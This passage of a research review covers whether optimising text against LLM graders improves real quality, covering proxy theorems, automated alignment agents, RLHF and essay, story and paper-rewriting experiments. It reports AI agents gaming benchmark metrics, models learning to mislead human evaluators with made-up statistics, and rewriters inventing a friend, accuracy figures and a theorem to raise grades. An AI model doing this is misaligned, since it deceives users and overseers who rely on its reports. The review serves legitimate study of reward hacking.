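ΔQ and ΔG are the average gains in quality and grade over the starting policy. In the starting policy's work, the two σs are the standard deviations of quality and grade, and r is the correlation between quality and grade. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the starting one. Like KL, it is zero when the two policies are identical, but it grows much faster when the optimised policy favours work that the starting policy almost never produced.

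The theorem applies when r is positive and the optimised policy does nothing that the starting policy could never have done. If the grade has then risen by more than √((1 − r²) · χ²) standard deviations, quality must have improved. Someone has to judge quality to estimate r, but they can do this on ordinary work before optimisation begins. In principle, a developer could then certify an improvement without reading the optimised work.

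*Correlated Proxies* states that its theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy will pass the test, so optimisation may not help. The paper also proves that an improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

Choosing the best of N drafts shows how strict the test is. When half the variance in the grade is noise, as in the earlier example, r is about 0.71. For best-of-N selection, χ² is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). The table gives the gains in standard deviations of quality.

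| Drafts | Actual gain | Gain the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.77 | none |

The guaranteed gain peaks at four drafts and disappears at thirteen, although the actual gain continues to grow. The theorem has to allow for any pattern of errors that fits the correlation, including errors that get worse as grades rise, which someone who knows only r can't rule out. When r is 0.42, roughly the figure for the free paper-reviewing service, the guaranteed gain is gone by five drafts. So the mathematics supports choosing among a few drafts with a good grader, but not most of the optimisation that people do in practice.

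A χ² penalty is stronger than a KL penalty at discouraging exploitation of the heavy-tailed errors that worried Kwa and colleagues. In the earlier example of a rare answer overrated by 1,000 points, exploiting the error barely increased KL. The same change measures 0.98 in χ², more than picking the best of three drafts (0.8).

*Correlated Proxies* also tests the idea on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the standard of quality. The starting model scored 16.37 on the larger reward model. Training against the small one without a penalty lowered this score to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. These gains are small compared with the loss that the penalties prevented. They also depend on using the best penalty strength, which had to be found with the larger model's scores. Someone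 with only one grader wouldn't have those scores.

Simulations with more measurable goals produced mixed results. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without restrictions, the automated cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps stuck. With the most successful limit on change, training on speed achieved about 84% of the improvement from training directly on commute times. In a simulated pandemic, where the proxy left out the political damage some decisions would cause, the figure was about 21%.

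### A long search with hidden tests

Held-out tests can provide evidence that an improvement is real, even when no theorem guarantees it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that spent up to two days trying to raise a set of benchmark scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then tested the results on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

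The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as stating falsehoods under pressure, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, or following instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. An agent would read earlier work, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any result, and train the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result for all five agents to read. On each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

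(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 53%. This makes it harder to get a high score by exploiting one benchmark.

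LLM graders supplied only part of the score. Some benchmarks used a fixed rule, some used a language model to grade free-form answers, and others scored the transcript of a longer exchange. The three tests of general ability that every method had to pass also used fixed rules. The agents used the results to choose between training methods, not as the reward during training. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence about searching against a mixture of automatic scores than about training on a single LLM grader.

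Each problem had one hidden benchmark. The one for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, used a new family of attacks and a rubric-based grader. On all ten problems, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the search had not improved results on these benchmarks, ten wins out of ten would happen only about one time in a thousand. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

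A further check used Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a grader scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. The selected methods also beat the untrained models on almost every problem in this check. Petri is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark, because the researchers used the benchmark to decide which leading method to examine further but selected nothing on the basis of Petri. Petri scores also improved as the benchmark scores rose, so the search had apparently not yet reached the point where higher benchmark scores stop bringing better Petri scores. One reservation is that the auditor and the grader were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same family of models as the agents.

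All these results compare a method with an untrained model. A method could beat the untrained model every time and still keep only a small part of the gain it made on the benchmarks the agents were trying to raise. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that gain as 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. However, the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck.

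Two other findings support the critics. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, and an author who revises against a single grader is in much the same position. The winning methods also made the small models worse at following instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed the ability test, but chance alone would rarely lower all ten scores. The search seems to have reduced quality in a way that the test was too loose to catch.

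Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the 39 became a reported result. By contrast, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a reasonably successful run at Arcadia Impact in which a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric.

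Defenders of optimising against LLM grades can limit which tasks they give to AI systems. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends giving them "number-go-up tasks", where anyone can easily check the score, while people decide which numbers are worth raising. That excludes much of the work people wanted LLM graders for. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating safety research more broadly could convince researchers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI agent is trying to sabotage the work.

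### People are exploitable too

Human ratings, which critics of LLM grades usually prefer, are also a proxy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make those ratings less accurate. They used two tasks with answer keys, so they could compare what people believed with what was true.

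In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

Having people rate answers during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic rewards. For the reading task, they used two reward models that imitate human judgements. One was trained on judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people relied on a few simple tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

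| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. The evaluators' false-positive rate, shown in the last column, rose by about 18 to 24 points. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

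The trained models had become more persuasive in ways a busy reader would struggle to notice. One model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The models' programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

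Defenders can fairly conclude that replacing an LLM grader with a person doesn't eliminate reward hacking. But Wen and colleagues had no comparison group trained on an LLM grader, so their experiment can't show which is easier to exploit. They also gave evaluators little time and used models with only 7 billion parameters. A specialist with an afternoon to spend might do much better, though that would be practical for every draft in few editing loops.

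### More attempts, uneven skill

Critics can reply that an LLM grader gives a search far more chances to find the grader's mistakes than a human grader would. The experiment by Chen and colleagues covered about 150 methods on three to five benchmarks of around 200 examples each, or 90,000 to 150,000 scored answers for a single problem. People would need at least 4,500 hours to grade that many at three minutes an answer. A person who grades ten drafts may also get suspicious when the same trick keeps turning up, while an LLM grader that starts afresh each time has no memory of earlier drafts.

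The reply is weaker against the way developers use human feedback. The models in Wen and colleagues' study learned from automatic imitations of human judgement, without querying a person during training. A search can query these imitations any number of times, and what the models learned from them also worked on people.

The other weakness is that graders are much better at some tasks than others, and TASTE shows how poor they can be at judging research. Baig and colleagues asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and then revise their scores. The benchmark keeps only judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about and pairs of proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs with a fairly clear winner.

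Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the benchmark's choices 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. With so few pairs, each model's figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, and almost all the models' results were hard to distinguish statistically from chance. The highest score in a large group of models is also likely to be partly luck.

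If grades and quality followed bell curves, 60% agreement would correspond to a correlation of about 0.31, and 77% to about 0.75. The real correlations are probably lower, because TASTE leaves out close comparisons. At a correlation of 0.31, the guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* covers picking the better of two drafts but not the best of three.

Models that are strong at other tasks can still be weak at this one. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

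The researchers still think that future models could match people. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals responded to different research questions. When both responded to the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it. An author using an edit loop could easily exploit that bias by repeatedly restating the question without improving the plan.

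A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the humans spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no web search. More effort might raise the model's score, but many graders in real edit loops also work quickly and without search, so its low score may be a reasonable guide to how well they grade.

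Models do much better at research when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments on AI research problems while a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human expert attempt with less than half the experimental computing and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The two benchmarks measure different skills and had different top models, but together they suggest that judging isn't always easier than producing. In TasteVal, a model could change course when a bad idea led to a bad result. A grader reading a proposal has no such results to learn from, and neither does an author who has only its grade.

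## Do human readers agree that the edited text is better?

TASTE measured how well graders judge proposals that nobody had revised to get a better grade. Testing whether such revision improves a text requires human readers. Pan and colleagues ran the first direct test of this kind, on application essays, and later studies used scientific papers, research plans and short stories. Readers usually preferred the optimised text to the starting text. Their preference was weaker than the grader's where the two can be compared, and they often liked some qualities of the new text but disliked others.

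### Twenty-three essays, five rounds

Pan and colleagues began with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications by 2019, before chatbots could have helped them. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both author and judge. The judge scored each essay out of 10 on style, depth of reflection, vividness of detail, and conventions (grammar and punctuation), and also gave an overall score. To keep the revisions going, the instructions required the judge to suggest improvements even to a good essay, and the author to make real edits instead of copying.

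The researchers also varied how much of the exchange each role could see. The author and the judge each saw either the last round or the last three, which made four combinations. Each combination used 23 essays, for a total of 92 sequences per model and 920 edited essays in all.

Three kinds of scorer used the same rubric, but they had different material in front of them:

- The *online judge* was the grader inside the loop. It had the current essay along with earlier drafts and its own earlier comments.
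- The *offline judge* was the same model with the same instructions, but it received one essay with no history, and its scores had no effect on later edits.
- The human raters also read one essay at a time. They were 23 freelancers, all native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities, who had passed a trial on essays of known quality. Three of them rated each essay, and nobody rated two versions from the same sequence.

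With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The online judge's scores then climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. Conventions was the only item on which the human scores kept rising. On the other three, they rose for about one round, then levelled off or eventually dropped.

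GPT-4 showed less of this. Its online scores were still too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds, so the gap looks more like score inflation than a loss of quality.

In one sample essay, a student describes leading a school choral-speaking team. GPT-3.5 changed heavy rain to "torrential rain" and added two closing sentences about trust and collaboration, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author model did not follow its instructions and returned the same essay word for word, but the judge lowered the detail score from 9 to 7. The study has no repeat-grading baseline, and a two-point change on unchanged text is a good reason to want one.

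In another sequence, GPT-4 as judge asked for more personal anecdotes in an essay on happiness. GPT-4 as author added a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer who had "learned to dance in the rain", and the judge then gave the essay 10 on every item. The model had no information about the student's friends, so it presumably made Lisa up. An invented friend is a serious fault in a college application, but the human raters had no way of detecting it, however carefully they read.

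### What inflated the scores

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge, being the same model, misread the rubric in the same way and drift towards essays that both overrate. The offline judge is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because it had the same weights, and presumably made the same errors in judgement, yet its scores agreed with the human ones. The finished essays therefore contained little that would lead GPT-3.5 to overrate them on a fresh reading, and the inflation must have depended on the conversation.

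A model's writing habits may also be a weaker guide to its preferences as a judge than one would expect. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training made the models' stories more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories when judging.

The experiment with histories narrows down the cause of the gap between judge and humans but doesn't settle it. The gap appeared when both roles saw one previous round and grew when both saw three. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A long history can't be the whole explanation, because the mismatched pairs had more to read than the pairs that saw one round each.

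Perhaps a judge that can see its own earlier comments gives an essay a higher score for following them. That would explain why the offline judge's scores weren't inflated, but not why the gap shrank when the judge saw three rounds and the author only one. Some of the pattern may be noise, because each combination had only 23 essays. Even when the gap is significant in one group and not in another, its size may not differ reliably between them.

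The easy remedy is to grade each draft in a new conversation. Anthropic's product already hides the author's reasoning from the grader, but this evidence suggests it should also hide the grader's previous verdicts.

Twenty-three essays of one genre can't show how common the problem is, and the 920 edited versions are too closely related to count as independent cases. Both models date from 2023, and two models are too few to establish that stronger ones resist the problem better. The study also had no comparison group of essays that a model rewrote five times without any grade, so repeated rewriting, rather than the grader, might have caused the fall in human scores.

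### Papers revised to attract citations

In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, applied much more optimisation to machine-learning papers. They first searched for a rubric that predicts citations. One language model proposed criteria, another scored papers on each one, and a regression used the scores to predict how many influential citations a paper would have after a year. The first model then revised the criteria, keeping whatever predicted best. The data came from 26,707 papers submitted to two large conferences.

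The best rubric's predictions were off by about 1.9 citations on average, compared with nearly 5 for predictions based on human reviewers' scores. The size of that advantage is uncertain because two of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. It reports an average of 2.07 citations and an error of 5.3 from always guessing that average, but citation counts can't be negative, so the error can't exceed twice the average, or 4.14.

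An edit loop then tried to raise each paper's rubric score. In each round, a grader scored the paper and commented, a rewriter replaced selected passages, and the grader scored the result. The loop ran for up to 120 rounds, always continuing from the best version so far. The rewriter couldn't edit tables and was told to leave the results alone, so any gain had to come from presentation. With OpenAI's o3, the average rubric score rose by 3.33 points for borderline papers, 2.98 for clear rejections and 1.67 for clear acceptances.

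Researchers and engineers who had relevant PhDs or were working towards them compared 364 original papers with their revisions, without knowing which was which. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs (79%). The revision received 74.5% of individual votes, and the paper's confidence interval of 70.1% to 79.0% is centred on this figure. All three readers chose the revision in 48% of pairs, and all three chose the original in 3%.

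This is good evidence for the defenders. A search of up to 120 rounds could have produced papers that experts disliked, but on the whole it didn't. The tight restrictions on editing may have helped.

The readers' preference is weaker evidence that the rubric was worth optimising for. Readers never compared the revisions with an ordinary copy-edit, which might have pleased them just as much. Zhao and colleagues also don't report whether readers preferred the revisions most often for the papers whose grades rose most, and they didn't test whether the revisions attract more citations. The rubric is based on features that correlate with citations in papers as their authors wrote them, and adding those features afterwards is the situation that causal Goodhart describes.

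Readers also judged overall quality rather than whether the text still matched the experiments. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriter may have introduced subtle errors. A clear but slightly wrong account of a method could easily win a blind comparison.

### Better plans that are harder to carry out

Asking readers about one quality at a time can reveal losses that an overall preference would not show. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. The grader used rubrics drawn from published papers, and the model writing the plans never saw those rubrics. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

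| Question put to the experts | Share favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer needless steps? | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model 31 times out of 33. The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, so the improvement was consistent but modest.

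The poor result on feasibility matches an error in the grader. During training, the grader gave the plans better and better marks for saving cost and effort, while a stronger model, whose marks did not count towards the reward, gave them worse ones. The experts agreed with the stronger model. Training therefore exploited the grader on one criterion but improved the plans on others, and a single overall grade would have hidden the difference.

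Goel and colleagues also used the stronger model to choose which version of the trained model to show the experts. They picked the one from step 100, shortly before the two graders' overall scores began to diverge at around step 120. The 70% figure therefore describes the model before that divergence.

### Stories

Fiction is harder to grade, and the results are more mixed. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write stories that scored well with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The rubric covered merits such as voice and character, and faults such as clichés and contradictions. They added a penalty for overwrought language after finding that models rewarded for the merits wrote purple prose.

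Two readers rated stories without knowing which model had written them. Counting ties as half, they preferred the trained model to its starting point in 67.5% of comparisons, and to an untrained model three times its size in 51.2%, effectively a draw. Gemini 3 Flash's pairwise ratings, on a separate set of prompts, favoured the trained model more strongly. They imply that it would win about 87% of the time against its starting point and 68% against the larger model. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was not used in the training, were closer to the readers' judgements. On one of the benchmarks from which the readers' stories came, GPT-5.4 scored the trained model at 70.3 and the larger one at 68.9.

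Some of the difference between Gemini and the readers is probably noise, because the two readers agreed only moderately, and disagreement pulls any preference towards 50%. In their comments, the readers liked the voice and ambition of the trained model's stories but noticed details that contradicted each other. They also found the language heavy and overloaded with jargon, so the penalty for overwrought prose was evidently too weak.

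In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) report the least encouraging result for graders. They trained a reward model on Reddit users' votes for short stories, and it agreed with those votes on 78% of new pairs of stories. They then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and selected the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. If the scores follow a bell curve, these two would typically be more than four standard deviations apart, so the better story should have been obvious. But 46 online readers chose the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time.

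This also affects how much weight to give the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, who measured the quality of machine-written stories with a judge trained on Reddit votes. Such a judge can predict votes on human-written stories fairly well and still predict poorly what people think of a model's stories.

Selection worked better in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), which used a reward model trained on professional writers' corrections to AI-written paragraphs. An editing model produced 20 revisions of each of 100 AI-written drafts of fiction, non-fiction or marketing copy, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. Nine professional writers then ranked three versions of each text without knowing their origin, with three writers ranking each set. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.58 for the selected revision, 2.09 for a random revision and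 2.26 for the first draft.

The random revision separates the effect of editing from the effect of selecting by score. Selection accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement in rank. That may be an underestimate, because the researchers had already discarded any revision that scored below the first draft. When two versions scored within half a point of each other, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one 55% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. This rose to 80% when the gap was more than three points.

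Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their reward model on corrections to AI text and then used it to judge more AI text, whereas the one in *LitBench* was trained on human stories and then used to judge a model's stories. The readers also differed, and professional writers may notice faults that online volunteers and paid crowd-workers overlook. Either difference could explain the gap between the two results.

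Most people who use an LLM grader for fiction don't train it first, and untrained graders often disagree with human readers. On Chakrabarty and colleagues' benchmark of writing preferences, GPT-4o agreed with people 41% of the time and o3 64%. General-purpose models averaged 53.9% in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which tested subjective preferences in writing. These are mostly older models, but *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that no automatic score, including LLM grades, is a reliable substitute for human ratings of stories. It suggests that LLM judges respond mainly to surface features of a text.

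Ornate language may be a weak point for language-model graders. Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, started with a plain scene of a man walking in the rain and added more and more mythological, technical and film-noir vocabulary. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 gave high marks to near-nonsense such as "Photons whispering prayers". The happiness essay in the study by Pan and colleagues also became more ornate, as its opening changed from "the grand tapestry of life" to "the grand waltz of life". However, its rubric listed metaphoric language among the marks of a top score.

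Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher quoted in The Star, doubts that people are very different from language-model graders. Human readers do sometimes overrate ornate writing, but readers of the *POLARIS* stories complained that there was too much of it.

People and graders seem to agree more about factual answers. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), ten graduate students compared answers produced using two automatic methods of improving a model's instructions. The sample was very small, with 20 questions on which an LLM judge had scored the two answers differently. On average, 87% of the students preferred the answer with the higher score. The criteria included accuracy and completeness, which are easier to agree on than whether a story is moving.

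### A test for current models

The newest grader used as an optimisation target in these experiments was Gemini 3 Flash, from 2025. None of the experiments compares a graded loop with an equally long series of ungraded rewrites, the comparison that matters most to someone deciding whether to use a grader.

A better test would use several hundred drafts from authors who can answer questions. A current model would revise each draft in three ways: one round with a grader's comments, ten rounds with a grader's comments, and ten rounds with only an instruction to improve the text. People from the intended audience, such as admissions officers for application essays, would compare the versions blind, with enough time to read them carefully. A new instance of the grader would also score every version several times, to separate real changes in the grade from chance and from the influence of the conversation.

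A test needs more drafts to detect a smaller preference. About 50 independent drafts give an 80% chance of detecting a 70–30 preference at the usual significance level. A 60–40 preference takes about 200 drafts, and a 55–45 preference takes nearly 800. Adding readers for the same draft reduces the noise but doesn't replace the need for more drafts.

Each text's author would then check every new factual claim, because an outside reader could not have known that Lisa was invented. A version that makes false statements about its author's life or experiments should count as a failure, even if readers love it.

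Defenders of grading should expect readers to prefer text edited over ten graded rounds to text edited over either one graded round or ten ungraded rounds. If critics are right, the grade will keep rising after the first round, but readers will increasingly choose the first-round version. Readers might also like the graded and ungraded versions equally. The grader would then have done no harm, but an author could have got the same improvement by asking the model to revise without grades.

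## Can presentation alone raise the grade?

When readers prefer an edited essay, it is hard to tell whether they like its new wording, its new content or both. The two are easier to separate in a scientific paper, because an editor can rewrite the abstract, introduction and discussion without changing the experiments, tables, equations or proofs. If an LLM grader then gives the paper a higher grade, the increase can't be due to better research.

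Four studies from 2026 used this idea, mostly on machine-learning papers. Their graders mainly followed the review form of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that rates papers out of 10. Rewriting could raise the grade in all four studies. How much it rose depended on the grader, the rewriting model, and how extensively the process searched.

### A single rewrite

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) picked 60 ICLR papers at random and gave a language model each paper's source file and an AI review of it. The model rewrote each paper once, with instructions to get a higher score, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and grader, the average grade rose by 0.45 points. Because the papers weren't chosen for low grades, bad luck in the first grading shouldn't explain the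 rise.

The rewritten papers were also more alike. The average similarity between two papers, measured by the wording and meaning of their abstracts and introductions, rose 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. The significance test used 6,903 pairs of papers, although 60 papers form only 1,770, so its tiny p-value deserves little weight. Baumann and colleagues worry that if conferences relied on such graders, scientific writing would converge on the style the graders reward.

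This experiment allowed some changes to content. The researchers told the model to keep all figures and tables, but also to add material that the review had found missing. They inspected five papers whose grades had risen by at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures and another had gained a theorem with no proof in the original. Part of the 0.45 may therefore come from made-up evidence.

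### Eight rounds with the evidence fixed

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, separated wording from evidence more strictly. Their editing model was allowed to rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could also rephrase the description of the methods and the analysis of the results without changing the facts. It could not change data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results.

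An edit loop ran for up to eight rounds on more than 500 unpublished papers. In each round, the grader reviewed the paper three times, the editing model revised the text in response, and the grader reviewed it again. Another model compared the old and new reviews. The loop kept a revision only if praise had increased, criticism had not become much harsher, and a combined score, based mostly on the grade, was higher than that of the best version so far.

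| Grader | Average grade before | Average grade after | Papers that rose by at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

The average rise across the three graders was 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. On the form that Yang and colleagues used, a 3 means reject, a 5 means just below the acceptance threshold, and a 6 means just above it. The form has no 4, so a paper's average grade rises by more than one point if two of its three reviews move from "reject" to "just below".

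On a subset of the papers, they compared their loop with simpler methods.

| Method | Rise with Sonnet 4 | Rise with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract only | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated revision with a fixed set of common edits | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Full loop | 1.53 | 1.02 |

The revision with a fixed set of edits achieved more than half of the full loop's gain in the same number of rounds, although it had no instruction to exploit the grader and did not tailor its edits to the grader's comments. An author who keeps revising might therefore inflate a grade considerably without meaning to.

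### More praise, but not always less criticism

Yang and colleagues also tracked how the written reviews changed. Praise became stronger in 86.1% of rounds. Criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in the other 31.6%. The two could even rise together: in 15.8% of the rounds that raised the overall grade, the grader had also become more critical. (The model that made these comparisons was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three graders, although the paper describes the judge as a separate model.)

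One paper in the study proposed a new way to measure how much information survives when software reduces complex data to a few dimensions. Its grade rose from 3 to 6. The first review criticised the paper for testing its measure on only two datasets. The revised paper described the same two datasets in more flattering terms, and the second review repeated that description as a strength while keeping a milder version of the criticism. The website for *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* prints the summaries from both reviews. The first says the authors "argue that" existing measures miss something, which is the paper's central idea, while the second states that idea as fact.

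Yang and colleagues conclude that graders confuse appearing to deal with a problem with solving it. The datasets are a good example, but another of their examples is weaker. The first review also criticised the paper for not analysing computing cost. That criticism disappeared after the editing model added an analysis to the discussion, but a human reviewer might reasonably have dropped it too.

When papers had concrete gaps in their experiments, such as a test on a single dataset, rewording raised their grades until they levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. The graders therefore still responded to missing evidence, as defenders of LLM grading would hope. But if a conference used the grades to decide which papers deserve a closer look, a paper that deserves a 3 would look borderline.

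### Does the gain survive a fresh review?

Yang and colleagues describe no separate set of reviews for the final papers. Their headline figure of 1.21 therefore appears to come from the same reviews the loop used to choose each version, so lucky grades may have inflated it.

Luck can explain only a small part of the gain, though. When the same grader reviewed the same paper three times, its grades had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.28 points, depending on the model, so an average of three grades would be off by about 0.06 to 0.16. If all eight versions of a paper were equally good and the errors followed a bell curve, the highest average would be too high by about 0.1 to 0.2 points.

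Much more of the gain was specific to the grader inside the loop. Yang and colleagues gave some of the finished papers to the other two models, which produced three new reviews of each. Grades rose by 0.88 on average, compared with 1.42 from the grader that the loop had optimised against. When one of these graders was a Claude model and the other a GPT model, the average rise was only 0.57, and the smallest was 0.13. Because the reviews are new, they confirm that a real shift in grades remains, but they can't show that the papers improved, since different graders may share the same errors.

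The papers' scientific content also changed more than the rules were meant to allow. Three people compared 30 originals with their revisions, without knowing which was which, and rated how well five aspects of the science matched. By the researchers' threshold, 20 of the 30 pairs had the same content. On a scale from 0 to 2, the match scored 1.93 for the experimental set-up but only 0.97 for the conclusions and main claims. What a paper concludes from its results is part of its science, although Yang and colleagues treat it as framing. Some of the revised papers probably got higher grades for claiming more on the same evidence.

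### Changing only the abstract

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract of each paper. Their main sample was 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI systems. The abstract made up about 3.5% of each paper, and the grader always received the whole main text.

A model reworded each abstract over five rounds, usually with four candidates per round, and kept the one with the highest average grade. The researchers tried three kinds of rewrite: a paraphrase with exactly the same meaning, a new abstract based on a summary of the paper, and a version that overstated the paper's contributions. They then compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight reviews of the reworded one.

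About 38% of papers had a statistically significant rise in their grade when the best of the three approaches was counted for each paper. Chance alone would produce at most 15%, since each of the three tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Among the papers for which the rewording succeeded, the average rise was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. These averages aren't comparable with the 1.21 points in the study by Yang and colleagues, which is an average over all papers.

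Li, Zhang and colleagues also report that more than 60% of papers received a higher average grade, whether or not the rise was significant. This is weak evidence if a rise under any of the three approaches counts, because even if all four versions of a paper were equally good, at least one of the three rewordings would beat the original 75% of the time, ignoring ties.

The effect was weaker on 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, where the abstract was only about 1.5% of the text. With Gemini as the grader, the most successful rewording approach produced a significant rise for four papers. With GPT-5.4 Mini, it did so for only one, which is what chance would produce.

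### Which wording matters

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, the largest of the four studies, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined which features of the wording affect the grade. They started with 120 ICLR submissions, spread evenly across human reviewers' ratings from very low to very high. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced 4,080 rewritten versions. Five graders then reviewed the originals and rewrites, 4,200 manuscripts in total.

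For most of these versions, the rewriting model changed one feature of the text in one direction, such as making the claims bolder, and made a separate version with the opposite change. If graders preferred any text that a language model had rewritten, both versions would score higher than the original. The table gives the average change in grade.

| Feature of the text | More of it | Less of it | Difference |
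|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Boldness of claims, including claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claimed scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the list of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of the technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
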